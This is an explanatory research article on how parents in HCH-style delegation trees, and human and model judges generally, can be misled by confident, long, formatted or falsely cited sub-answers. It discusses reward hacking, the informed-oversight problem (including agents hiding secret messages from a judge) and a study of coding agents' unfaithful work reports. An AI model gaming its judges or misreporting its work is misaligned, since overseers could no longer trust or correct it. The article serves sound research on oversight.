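# Goodhart pressure between the levels of HCH trees when parents judge sub-answers by surface features

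## What is an HCH tree, and how is one approximated by training?

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment about how a person could answer questions far too large to handle alone. The person splits a question into pieces, gives them to perfect simulations of themselves and combines the answers. Each simulation can do the same with its piece, so the simulations form a tree. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, use HCH to describe what certain kinds of training ought to produce.

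A parent is a node that asks a sub-question, and a child is the node that answers it with a sub-answer. Parents delegate work that they lack the ability or time to do, so they often cannot check the result in depth. They may instead judge it by surface features, which are properties anyone can see without checking the content, such as confidence, fluency, length or formatting. If selection or training then favours sub-answers with those features, the features will spread whether or not the answers improve, an effect called Goodhart pressure.

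### A small tree

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, wrote up the idea of HCH in January 2016 and reposted it on the forum LessWrong in November 2018. *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question Q by perfectly imitating how Hugh would answer Q if he had access to the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano thought this was the best available way to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment", though he added that it had plenty of problems.

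Suppose somebody asks Hugh on 10 February whether a tenant can end a lease in March. The lease is long, so instead of reading it all, Hugh asks one copy of himself what notice clause 14 requires and a second whether the tenant has already sent any notice. The first copy finds that clause 14 depends on a definition in clause 2, and asks a third copy what that definition means. The third copy can answer without asking another, so the branch ends there. The first copy uses that answer to work out that the notice period is two months, and tells Hugh. The second copy reports that the tenant has sent nothing. Two months from 10 February is 10 April, so Hugh answers no.

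Suppose Hugh could get either of two sub-answers about clause 14. In the first, the writer takes a couple of sentences to answer "probably two months", adding that this depends on how one reads the definition in clause 2 and that they are not certain. The second has a heading, "one month" in bold, two tidy bullet points and no expressed doubts. The first answer is right. Hugh hasn't read the lease, though, so he may well think the second is better, and if he believes it, he will wrongly tell the tenant that they can leave on 10 March.

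Readers of Christiano's post asked how the recursion ends. Vaniver, a commenter, replied that it depends on what Hugh does. If he passes each question on unchanged, the result is an infinite tower in which nobody does any work. If he answers what he can and splits only what he cannot, the branches end, and a copy that gets stuck can also report that to its parent. Christiano conceded that if the recursion never ends, HCH has no unique definition even for a fixed person, and some of the possible solutions may be bad. Another commenter, cousin_it, had given the example of a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer.

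The same commenter proposed a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day to think and can ask ten queries. Christiano guessed that a slightly strengthened version of this tree could start without calculus and arrive at something like general relativity, and noted that most people were less hopeful. A tree of that size contains about 1.1 billion person-days of work, or three million years. The person at the top sees ten sub-answers and has a day to deal with them.

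### Predicting the person or pleasing the person

Nobody can simulate a person perfectly, so Christiano also defined versions of HCH that a machine-learning system could implement. In HCH with a predictor, a prediction algorithm replaces the copies of the person. It outputs its prediction of what the person would say after consulting that same system. In max-HCH, a reinforcement learning algorithm replaces the copies. This algorithm tries outputs, receives scores and learns to score higher. It outputs whatever gets the best evaluation from a person who has consulted that same system.

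For clause 14, the predictor estimates what Hugh would write if he had read the clause with help, so if Hugh would hedge, the predicted answer hedges too. The maximiser instead searches for the text that Hugh, as judge, would mark highest. If Hugh and his helpers like the look of the one-month answer and fail to notice that it is wrong, the maximiser chooses it.

Choosing between them is harder because Christiano's intuition was that the predictor version is the less capable of the two. Neither version can be more capable than the algorithm inside it, and he thought max-HCH could probably match its algorithm while the predictor version probably could not. He also saw a tradeoff within each version. When the person is more guarded about the help they receive, the system is less capable but more likely to reflect that person's interests.

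In an earlier wording of *Humans Consulting HCH*, Christiano stressed that max-HCH is quite different from an algorithm that maximises the score the ideal tree would give. He expected that algorithm to act much better. Conventional training can't use the ideal tree's scores, because nobody has the tree to produce them. The available scores come from a real person with imperfect help.

As a rule of thumb, Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* suggests learning from the user's approval for weak reasoners, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation for reasoners powerful enough to copy human behaviour well. But practical systems are likely to be very strong in some respects and below human level in others, so both recommendations can apply to the same system.

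### The amplify-and-distill loop

A training method can approach the tree one level at a time. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, called theirs Iterated Amplification. It starts with a person, H, and a model, X, that at first answers at random. Amplification means letting H answer a question with the help of many calls to the current X. Distillation means training X to do directly what H and those calls did slowly. In the 2018 version four processes run side by side:

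1. H receives a question and asks a sub-question, which X answers. After a fixed number of such exchanges H writes a final answer, and the system stores the whole transcript.
2. A second model, H′, learns from the transcripts to predict H's sub-questions and final answers.
3. H′ takes over H's role and, with X's help, answers many more questions than a person would have time for.
4. X learns to produce those answers in one step, without the sub-questions.

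Early in training, the sub-answer about clause 14 is gibberish, but H can still answer a few simple questions without help, such as what the definition in clause 2 means. X learns to copy those answers. Once X can supply the definition, H can work out clause 14, and X learns to copy that answer too. Eventually X answers the March question directly. At each stage, H with several copies of X answers modestly better than X alone, and X is trained to match those answers, which improve as X does.

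Christiano and colleagues wrote that, if all goes well, the model X ends up approximating an exponentially large team of copies of H. Each iteration splits a question only once, so training never builds the full tree, and the finished model may reach its answers in a quite different way. Rounds of training take the place of the ideal tree's levels, and when H accepts a bad sub-answer in one round, the mistake can enter the data for the next.

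OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) illustrates the method with a larger task, defending a computer network. A person splits it into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The smallest pieces are tasks like deciding whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The method assumes that a person can split tasks into clear parts and do the smallest parts unaided. These assumptions don't cover whether the person can recognise a bad sub-answer about the routers.

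*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (paulfchristiano, 2019) sets out the usual analogy between the question-answering loop and AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program. One of the program's learned functions suggests moves, a 1,600-step search improves on them, and the function then learns to predict what the search will choose. But a game of Go has a winner, which gives the training an outside check. Christiano agreed with a commenter that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this sense than amplification in general. Iterated Amplification has no outside measure of a good answer. The standard depends only on how H combines sub-answers, so if H is swayed by tidy formatting, no final score will reveal it.

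The distillation step can train X either to reproduce the amplified system's answers (imitation) or to give answers that the amplified judge rates highly (approval). Christiano and colleagues used imitation, with a hand-written algorithm in place of H, but they suspected that many important applications would need a learned reward instead.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, argued that imitation training tends towards HCH, given unlimited data, model size and training time. The limit of approval training is, in general, a different tree, in which people alternate with models. Each model maximises the approval of a person who is consulting an older model, which was itself trained to maximise the approval of a person consulting one older still. "HCH" is therefore a loose name for what approval training approximates, and arguments about the safety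 of a tree made only of people do not carry over to this mixed tree.

Tree-like systems now exist, though usually without a person at each node. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) trained models that call themselves on subtasks, each in its own context. They proved that every computable problem has a recursive decomposition in which each subtask needs exponentially less active context than ordinary step-by-step generation does. This result doesn't show whether a parent can tell when a returned result is wrong.

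There is much less evidence on amplification as a method of oversight. In late 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed it among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks. Splitting a question can also go wrong before a parent judges any sub-answers. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a test in which delegating subtasks helped with factual and reading-comprehension questions but failed completely at detecting deception. The subtasks covered what a conversation was about, but not whether the assistant in it was behaving suspiciously.

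### Goodhart's law

Goodhart was writing about British monetary policy in 1975, and his point was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once somebody leans on it for control. The popular version is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The measure is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the thing people want. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divided the failures into four kinds:

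- Regressional: choosing by an imperfect proxy also means choosing for its errors. The pupil with the top mark is probably able, and probably had a lucky day as well.
- Extremal: at extreme values the usual relation breaks down. A wind gauge that is a good guide to storm damage in ordinary weather may read too low once the wind exceeds its design limits.
- Causal: somebody changes the proxy by a route that leaves the goal where it was. A teacher who alters pupils' marks has taught them nothing.
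- Adversarial: another agent, with other aims, works on the proxy. In a story from colonial India, the British paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to kill.

In a simple model of regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the goal plus random noise. If the goal and the noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable, an answer that scores two points above average is on average only one point better than average. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. It is also mild, because the highest-scoring answer is still the best bet when no other effect is present. Hugh can then reasonably favour confident copies of himself, provided that confidence and correctness are at least somewhat correlated.

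*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objected to an earlier version of the list, arguing that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that "regressional" does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection has some force for HCH trees. A parent who occasionally trusts the wrong child has a noisy proxy, and most people would not call that a Goodhart problem. Thousands of rounds of training on the parent's ratings are different, because they can push answers to extremes the parent has never seen, or raise confidence directly without improving correctness.

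*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls a trained model's proxy reward misspecified when it fails to rank outputs as the true objective would. Hugh's rating fails in this way if he puts the tidy one-month answer above the hedged two-month one. A single reversed pair may do little harm. Reward hacking begins when optimisation shifts probability towards outputs with a high proxy reward and performance on the true objective suffers. Early in training, proxy reward and true performance tend to rise together, so good early results are weak evidence that the proxy is safe to optimise further.

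*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports an experiment similar to the lease example. The proxy reward favoured surface features of legal answers, including citations, legal jargon and length, and training increased all of them. Over about 15,000 reward calls, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed near zero. In the second half of training, the proxy averaged 1.02 and the true reward 0.03. The answers looked more like good legal work but got neither better nor measurably worse. The experiment had no tree of parents and children, and the reward included the surface features by design, so it is evidence about what happens once a judge rewards such features, not about how often a parent would reward them.

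## How much of a sub-answer can a parent check?

Hugh goes by headings and bold type partly because he lacks the time to check what the sub-answers say. If the person at the top of cousin_it's ten-level tree spends an entire eight-hour day checking, each of the ten sub-answers gets 48 minutes, though each took about 111 million person-days to produce. The same shortage limits checking in training. Christiano noted that if judging an answer takes ten times the resources of producing it, the judge has to look at fewer than one answer in ten.

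The parent also sees very little of the work. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, studied recursive models in which the child returns its answer to the parent but not its scratch work. A model that read everything in one long sequence failed on reasoning only modestly longer than its training examples, because it had learned shortcuts from text outside the current subtask. The isolated model stayed accurate on much longer problems. Designers therefore have a good reason to hide the material that a parent would need for checking. The 2025 text of *Recursive Language Models* reproduces a prompt with stricter rules. Each sub-model never sees the overall problem and returns only a final value, and later calls must use earlier values exactly, without recomputing them.

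If the child adds anything to its answer, it is usually an account of what it did, and such accounts are often wrong. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports that coding agents had written for developers with records of what the agents had done. In 37% of the reports, at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond them. One agent, asked to repair a database, reported that its change made sure the necessary tables existed. The user restarted the server and got the same errors, because the agent's new routine discarded every database command it should have run. A developer who checked only whether the agent had changed the code would have missed the problem, because it had.

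Checking works much better when the checker has the agent's logs. The same team built a detector on the model GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with those logs. It scored 93% on macro-F1, a measure that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. GPT-6 Astra scored about 13 points lower when given the same logs and a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. A parent who receives only the report can't use either method.

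A cleverer parent doesn't necessarily solve this. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) had three model judges read the same answers with and without the source material. The strongest judge did worse without the source than a mid-tier judge did with it. The errors contradicted the source but fitted the rest of the answer, so even careful rereading could not expose them. Hugh has the same problem with clause 14, because "one month" and "two months" are equally plausible to someone who hasn't seen the lease. Access to the source isn't always enough either. In some of the tests, the judge had the relevant text, but it was apparently too long for the judge to use.

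### Informed oversight

Christiano calls the general difficulty the informed oversight problem. A judge wants to reward an agent for good answers, but the agent has information about its answers that the judge lacks. His original example was plagiarism. Suppose a judge rewards an AI for original art, and the AI copies an obscure picture. The judge has never seen the source, so the copy just looks like a good picture. To detect the copying, even a judge much cleverer than the AI would have to search everything the AI could have copied.

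jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, set the problem out more formally. Agent A produces an output y and receives a reward B(y) from a judge B, who really cares about a different quantity, U(y). If B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, meaning roughly that A can't predict which way B's estimate will err, then A does best by B's real standard when it maximises its reward. But A may have had thoughts on the way to y that B never had, and then it can predict B's errors even if B is the smarter of the two.

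Suppose A solves a Sudoku that has many solutions and gives B only some of the squares. B can solve the puzzle too, but most of B's solutions don't match A's squares, so B can't tell whether A's squares belong to any complete solution. In another of jessicat's examples, B wants cat pictures without secret messages. B can't detect the messages and must give every picture the same score, so A has no incentive to keep messages out.

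One remedy is to let B see A's thinking as well as its output. But as jessicat noted, B would then have to understand something about how A's mind works. Christiano made a similar point about an agent that defends a computer network, where a judge could watch every bit that crosses an interface and still miss the attack.

In the comments on Christiano's posts, Wei Dai asked why the judge couldn't give a low rating to anything it didn't understand. This would limit the agent to the judge's level, but amplification could raise that level later. Christiano gave the example of an action X that works well for reasons that are very hard to discover. A judge who insists on understanding will never approve X. Amplification may eventually produce a judge who can explain X, but by then the agent will be capable enough to find a more sophisticated action Y, which the new judge won't understand.

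Wei Dai then suggested that the judge could approve X after seeing that it had worked. Christiano replied that this brings the original problem back, because the agent may know why the result wasn't as good as it looked. He also doubted that anyone could separate the actions a judge understands from the rest, since a judge can foresee only some of any action's consequences.

Wei Dai's rule would make Hugh reject both answers about clause 14 of the lease, so he would avoid the wrong one but have nothing to tell the tenant. The rule rejects useful answers when the judge can't follow their reasoning, and Christiano thought there were too many such answers for a cautious system to compete with a less cautious one. He thought imitation training also needs informed oversight, but only to catch a model that has developed its own aims. In approval training, the judge's ignorance also distorts the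 reward.

### The regress of checking

Hugh can always ask another copy of himself whether a sub-answer is right, but the reply is another sub-answer that he has to decide whether to believe. If he asks a third copy to check the second copy's reply, he has used three of his ten queries on clause 14 and is still relying only on what the copies told him.

Andreas Stuhlmüller founded Ought, a non-profit that studied how to delegate open-ended thinking. In a 2019 talk, he said that people who delegate a hard question often can't judge the result, because it may take ten years to become clear. They can't judge the reasoning either, because the experts they went to know far more than they do. He proposed factored evaluation, which splits up the judging until each piece is small enough for somebody to check directly.

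His worked example was Project Habakkuk, a British wartime plan to build an aircraft carrier out of ice and wood pulp. One expert answers that the plan had fundamental problems, and another that it could have worked if military commanders had not opposed it. The judge hasn't read the article on the project and finds both answers plausible, so she asks for the best argument. She is told that the presenters of the television programme *MythBusters* built a boat from the same material. When she asks how strong this argument is, she is told that the presenters didn't think the method would work at scale. She asks whether this is true and receives two quotations from the article. One is about the material being bulletproof, and the other reports that the presenters built a small boat but doubted that anyone could build an aircraft carrier that way. She can now choose between the answers without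 knowing anything else about Project Habakkuk.

The regress ends here because anyone can check the answer to the last question. Every branch that matters needs such an endpoint, and the tree must be able to reach it with the queries it has. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026) describes recursive models that failed at this by looping, launching new calls to verify answers they had already extracted. In one run, DeepSeek v3.2 spent more than twelve minutes on a question about how common a particular label was.

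Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, ended the regress with help from outside the tree. Their model invents subtasks for copies of itself, so the subtasks have no answer key. Before a child starts, the parent writes a weighted list of criteria, and another call to the same model later uses it to mark the child's work. An untrained model wrote poor criteria, and training on its marks helped little. The researchers therefore trained it to write criteria that ranked successful attempts above failed ones, with an external verifier or judge deciding which attempts had succeeded. They didn't train it on the success of the whole task, because the same model does the work and sets the marks, so the marks could rise without the work improving.

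Rewarding children by the trained criteria worked better than using the external judge's scores directly, which is encouraging for trees in which parents do the judging. But the marker saw the child's full record as well as its answer, and the tests were text-based games in which a program can check whether a task succeeded. An HCH parent with an open-ended question has neither the full record nor such a program.

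### Ought's experiments with people

Ought began by splitting up tasks themselves, but found that any interesting task needed an enormous tree. It decided that judging answers would often be easier than producing them, so it tried factored evaluation on human participants. Its example was a Sudoku, which is much easier to check than to solve. That is true of a finished grid, but a parent in a tree often receives something more like jessicat's handful of squares.

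In experiments that Ought reported in October 2019, a judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, far less than the review. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer, and the other tried to trick the judge with a plausible but wrong one. The judge could ask up to six questions before choosing. Each question started the same game with a new judge, who chose between an honest and a malicious reply. A branch ended when a judge chose without asking anything further. Nobody could lie about what the review said or where a quotation came from.

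Ought concluded that it had not yet shown the method worked reliably. In one tree, 22 participants worked on 195 assignments covering 42 sub-questions over more than two months without reaching an answer at the top. To get trees to finish, Ought introduced a version in which the two experts agree to explore a single branch and concede the rest. Ought had also expected players to discover good questioning strategies by trying to win, but most of the strategies they found suited only the rules of the game and the music reviews. Even skilled participants sometimes misread a question or a passage and let the malicious expert win, so Ought planned to give each subtask to several people and pool their votes.

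The next experiment, reported in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, January 2020), used smaller trees and fixed arguments. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, with quotations supporting subclaims and subclaims supporting the main claim. A second expert added quotations that undermined it. Each judge saw one step of the argument, without the review or the other steps, and estimated how likely that step's conclusion was to be true. The system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

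Requiring every step to pass makes it harder for true claims to be accepted. If a true claim rests on four steps and each has a 90% chance of passing, independently of the others, all four pass only about 66% of the time. But the rule also lets judges reject a false claim by finding one bad step.

Ought analysed 49 trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, with a total of 2,722 judgments. Judges did no better than chance when they saw no argument. The system classified 69% of claims correctly with the full two-level argument (depth 2) and 65% with a one-level argument, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Ought chose the settings behind the 69% and 65% figures after seeing the data, and the results don't show whether the second level helped.

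The settings determined how to pool several judges' estimates of one step. Ought ranked the estimates from lowest to highest, took the one at a chosen percentile and compared it with a threshold. With seven or eight estimates per step, the 1st percentile is close to the estimate of the most doubtful judge, while the 50th is the middle estimate. Ought gave three examples for the two-level trees:

| Percentile | Threshold | Precision: accepted claims that were true | Recall: true claims accepted | Accuracy |
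|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| 25th | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| 50th | 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 |

The top row has high precision because the most doubtful judge decides, but this rule also rejects most true claims. Taking the middle estimate worked badly because the judges leaned towards "true". On most steps their average estimate was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Judges who saw only the claim, without an argument, had a median estimate of 50% for both true and false claims. So reading an argument for the claim seems to have caused the lean, although the experiment wasn't designed to test this.

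At the middle setting, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its controversial reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. None showed that the reviewer was excited about the political statement, and the excitement was in fact about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, and had no sentence to quote that would show the evidence was missing.

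In other cases a short quotation was misleading. Ought described quotations that would lead someone who saw only the quotation to think a claim more than 60% likely, when someone who had read the whole review would think it less than 10% likely. One reviewer called a film's activists "kids" and "brats", which suggested they were in high school. He meant that they were immature adults, but the evidence for this was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and a rebuttal was limited to about 200.

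This is fairly good evidence that a judge who sees one small piece of an argument will often pass a bad one, but weaker evidence about trees in general. The person who wrote each claim also built the argument for it, the experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the study, and some judges saw more than one step of the same tree. Nobody trained a model on the judges' ratings, and Ought did not vary the confidence, fluency or formatting of the arguments. Surface features could have a large influence on a parent who makes mistakes like these judges did, but the results don't show that surface features caused any of the errors. After Evans (2020) shared the results on LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, Wei Dai commented that they did not seem very conclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-up.

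Ought also created the gap between judge and expert by hiding a text from the judge, whereas a real parent may have the text but lack the skill to use it. This difference matters for debate, where two models argue opposite sides before a judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises experiments in which debate helped by bringing hidden passages to the judge's attention. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) notes mixed results when the judge has the same information as the debaters.

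### The same mistakes in model judges

Since 2025, researchers have found similar weaknesses in language models that judge other models' work, though these studies use single answers rather than trees. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) had 14 models judge feedback on 366 faulty programs written by high-school students. Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge like this looks accurate overall, but its approval is weak evidence that feedback is valid. At those rates, about 6% of the feedback it approves is still invalid.

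As in Ought's trees, pooling helped most when a minority of objections was enough to reject an answer. A majority vote of the 14 models caught 19% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that four or more models objected to caught 31%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed feedback that people had already labelled valid or invalid to find that cut-off, just as Ought needed to know which claims were true to find its best settings. A parent with a new kind of question has no labelled answers to use in this way.

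These judges are older models, but an August 2026 study found that newer ones had much the same trouble with missing evidence as Ought's participants. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took accurate notes of medical consultations and made copies with a single error. Judges rated each version with access to the consultation transcript. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight judge designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling the flawed note from the accurate one when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) had already reported that language models were poor at noticing omissions, even in simple tests.

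Voting and better wording did not make the judges reliable. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and check the note for each one, but their most sensitive version caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the accurate ones. The method also needs the source text, which for Hugh is the lease. If he had the lease and enough time to use the method, he would hardly need the sub-answer.

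Models may be worse than people at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors. Ought's participants did miss omissions, but they were looking at a few lines of an argument and couldn't see the review.

Adding another check can make a judge less accurate. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026), ten model judges assessed factual claims from the same evidence, and a validation step then reviewed their verdicts. For seven of the ten, this step removed more correct verdicts than it added. The judges also tended to fail on the same claims. On 26 claims, at least seven judges declined to decide, although the reference answer was a definite yes or no.

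Shared errors limit how much any form of pooling can help. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites research on more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Ought's judges were at least different people, whereas the copies in an HCH tree are all the same person. If Hugh shows ten copies the same tidy answer about clause 14 and asks them the same question, he should expect the same verdict ten times. He would have to give the second copy a different question or a different part of the lease to learn anything from it.

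## Do judges rely on confidence, fluency and formatting?

Hugh has a sensible reason to prefer the confident answer about clause 14. His copies are trying to help him, and someone who has read a clause carefully usually sounds surer of it than someone who has skimmed it. The cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers explains that when people communicate how uncertain they are, a group can combine their knowledge and work out how much to trust each person.

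### What a confident tone is worth

A source is calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that about 70% of the answers it calls 70% certain are right. Hugh's copies don't give percentages, but their wording can still carry information. Suppose that 70% of their answers about leases are right, and that they sound confident in 80% of their right answers but only 30% of their wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that a confident answer is right is

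(0.7 × 0.8) / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.56 / 0.65 ≈ 86%.

For a hedged answer, the same calculation gives 0.14 / 0.35, or 40%.

Hugh has one answer of each kind, and they contradict each other. Suppose one of them must be right, and he thinks one month and two months equally likely before he notices the wording. If the notice period is one month, the chance that the one-month answer sounds confident and the two-month answer hedges is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If it is two months, the chance of this wording is 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Hugh should therefore give the one-month answer a probability of 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%. That answer is wrong this time, but the confident answer would be right in about nine out of ten such cases.

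This result depends on only 30% of the copies' wrong answers sounding confident. If 80% of them did, as with the right answers, a confident answer would be right 70% of the time, the same as any other answer. If Hugh still relied on the old figures, he would estimate that chance at 86%, and he couldn't discover the mistake by reading the answer more closely.

### Confidence and invented authority

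People respond to stated uncertainty, and this helps them when the uncertainty is real. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people, most of whom lacked the knowledge to check, to estimate how likely a language model's answers were to be right. The models' internal confidence, meaning the probability they assigned to their own answers, was higher for a random right answer than for a random wrong one 75% to 78% of the time. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, their estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' usual wording therefore failed to convey much of the information in their internal confidence.

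The researchers then had the models open their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants trusted the explanations more when the wording was more confident. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the questions didn't improve. When participants rejected the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Hugh would have a similar problem with an honest hedge, because he would have reason to doubt "two months" but wouldn't know what else the notice period might be.

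Confident wording also sways judges when nothing justifies the confidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers carefully checked a subset. The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

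Across the whole set, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that this doesn't show which causes which, since good answers may sound more assertive. While relying on assertiveness, which was misleading, the crowdworkers made little use of a surface feature that was related to real quality, the complexity of the language. The researchers found fewer factual errors in answers with more complex language, but the crowdworkers' error counts hardly varied with complexity.

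Recent model judges resist confident wording better, at least on questions they can answer themselves. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave three models pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, and made the wrong one look more convincing. To test confidence, they worded the wrong answer definitely and the right one tentatively. To test authority, they added made-up citations, institutions and scholarly jargon to the wrong answer. To test formatting, they added equations, step headings and labels to wrong maths answers and left the right ones as plain text. They took the length test, which also used maths problems, from earlier work. Each test had 500 pairs, and the table gives the share of pairs in which the judge chose the right answer.

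| Judge | Confident wording | Invented authority | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99% | 79% | 98% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 71% | 95% | 95% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 93% | 51% | 91% | 76% |

Judges also get plain pairs wrong, so some of the remaining mistakes may have nothing to do with presentation. Still, scores for invented authority were strikingly low, with Gemma doing no better than chance at choosing between two answers.

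Other judges have done the opposite and marked down answers with invented citations. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested seven language models and eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. It added an invented book reference, web address or quotation to one of two answers. The typical decision model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81% when the citation was on the worse answer, and fell to 41% when it was on the better one. The 2026 language models also became less likely to choose the better answer when it carried an invented citation.

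In *Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) found an equally strong penalty when judges marked single answers out of ten. An irrelevant or incorrect reference cut GPT-4o's average mark from 9.12 to 3.94, slightly more than a factual error did.

Plausibility may explain some of the disagreement. One quotation in Lukassen and colleagues' test had Nelson Mandela commenting on a question about a bird leaving its nest, and a judge who distrusts that answer is arguably being sensible. The researchers say that only a test with real citations could settle whether the penalty is a bias. A copy of Hugh who writes "clause 14, line 3" gives Hugh a much more ordinary reference, and neither experiment shows how he would react to it.

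### Length and explanations

Longer explanations tend to raise human readers' trust more than they raise accuracy. Steyvers and colleagues compared bare statements such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]" (about 9 words) with short explanations (24 to 34 words) and long ones (64 to 115 words). Trust rose with each step up in length, but participants scored 0.57 at telling right answers from wrong ones with the bare statements and 0.54 with the long explanations, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

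*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In the study, 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer related questions. Their average confidence was 4.38 out of 5 with GPT-4's explanations and 3.21 without them, but their accuracy was only slightly higher with the explanations, at 63% compared with 61%.

A third experiment is more favourable to explanations than its own conclusion suggests. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, showed high-school graduates a model's answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most of them to solve, and half the answers were wrong. Participants earned a bonus for each correct verdict. The acceptance rates for wrong answers below follow from the accuracy figures that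 the researchers report:

| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% |

Palod and colleagues call such explanations persuasive but not informative. Yet acceptance rose by about 15 percentage points for right answers and by only 2 to 5 for wrong ones, so the explanations did carry some information. Each group had just 25 people, so the smaller differences are uncertain. For an HCH parent, it is more worrying that participants accepted over half of the wrong answers even when shown the full reasoning.

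Length also predicts which answers people prefer. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. Arena found that length was the dominant style factor in these votes and that formatting mattered much less. In a later analysis, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues estimated a coefficient of 0.24 for length, against 0.03 for headings, 0.02 for lists and 0.01 for bold text. These figures come from ordinary votes, not an experiment, so longer answers may have won partly because they contained more of what the visitor wanted.

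Model judges no longer all prefer longer answers. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) expanded answers to nearly three times their length without improving them, and scored each judge from −1 (always prefers the shorter answer) to +1 (always prefers the longer one). Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, but GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly preferred the shorter answers at −0.12. In a second test, where the shorter answers had been cut off and it was therefore reasonable to prefer the longer ones, all five judges chose the complete version in at least 88% of cases.

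By October 2026, the strongest judges had gone further and were penalizing padding. Lukassen and colleagues found that all five of their 2026 language models marked down a better answer when it was padded, whereas GPT-3.5 Turbo had rewarded padding. Gao and colleagues also found a small penalty, with verbosity lowering GPT-4o's average mark from 9.12 to 8.78. But they had started from answers with top marks, which left little room for verbosity to raise them.

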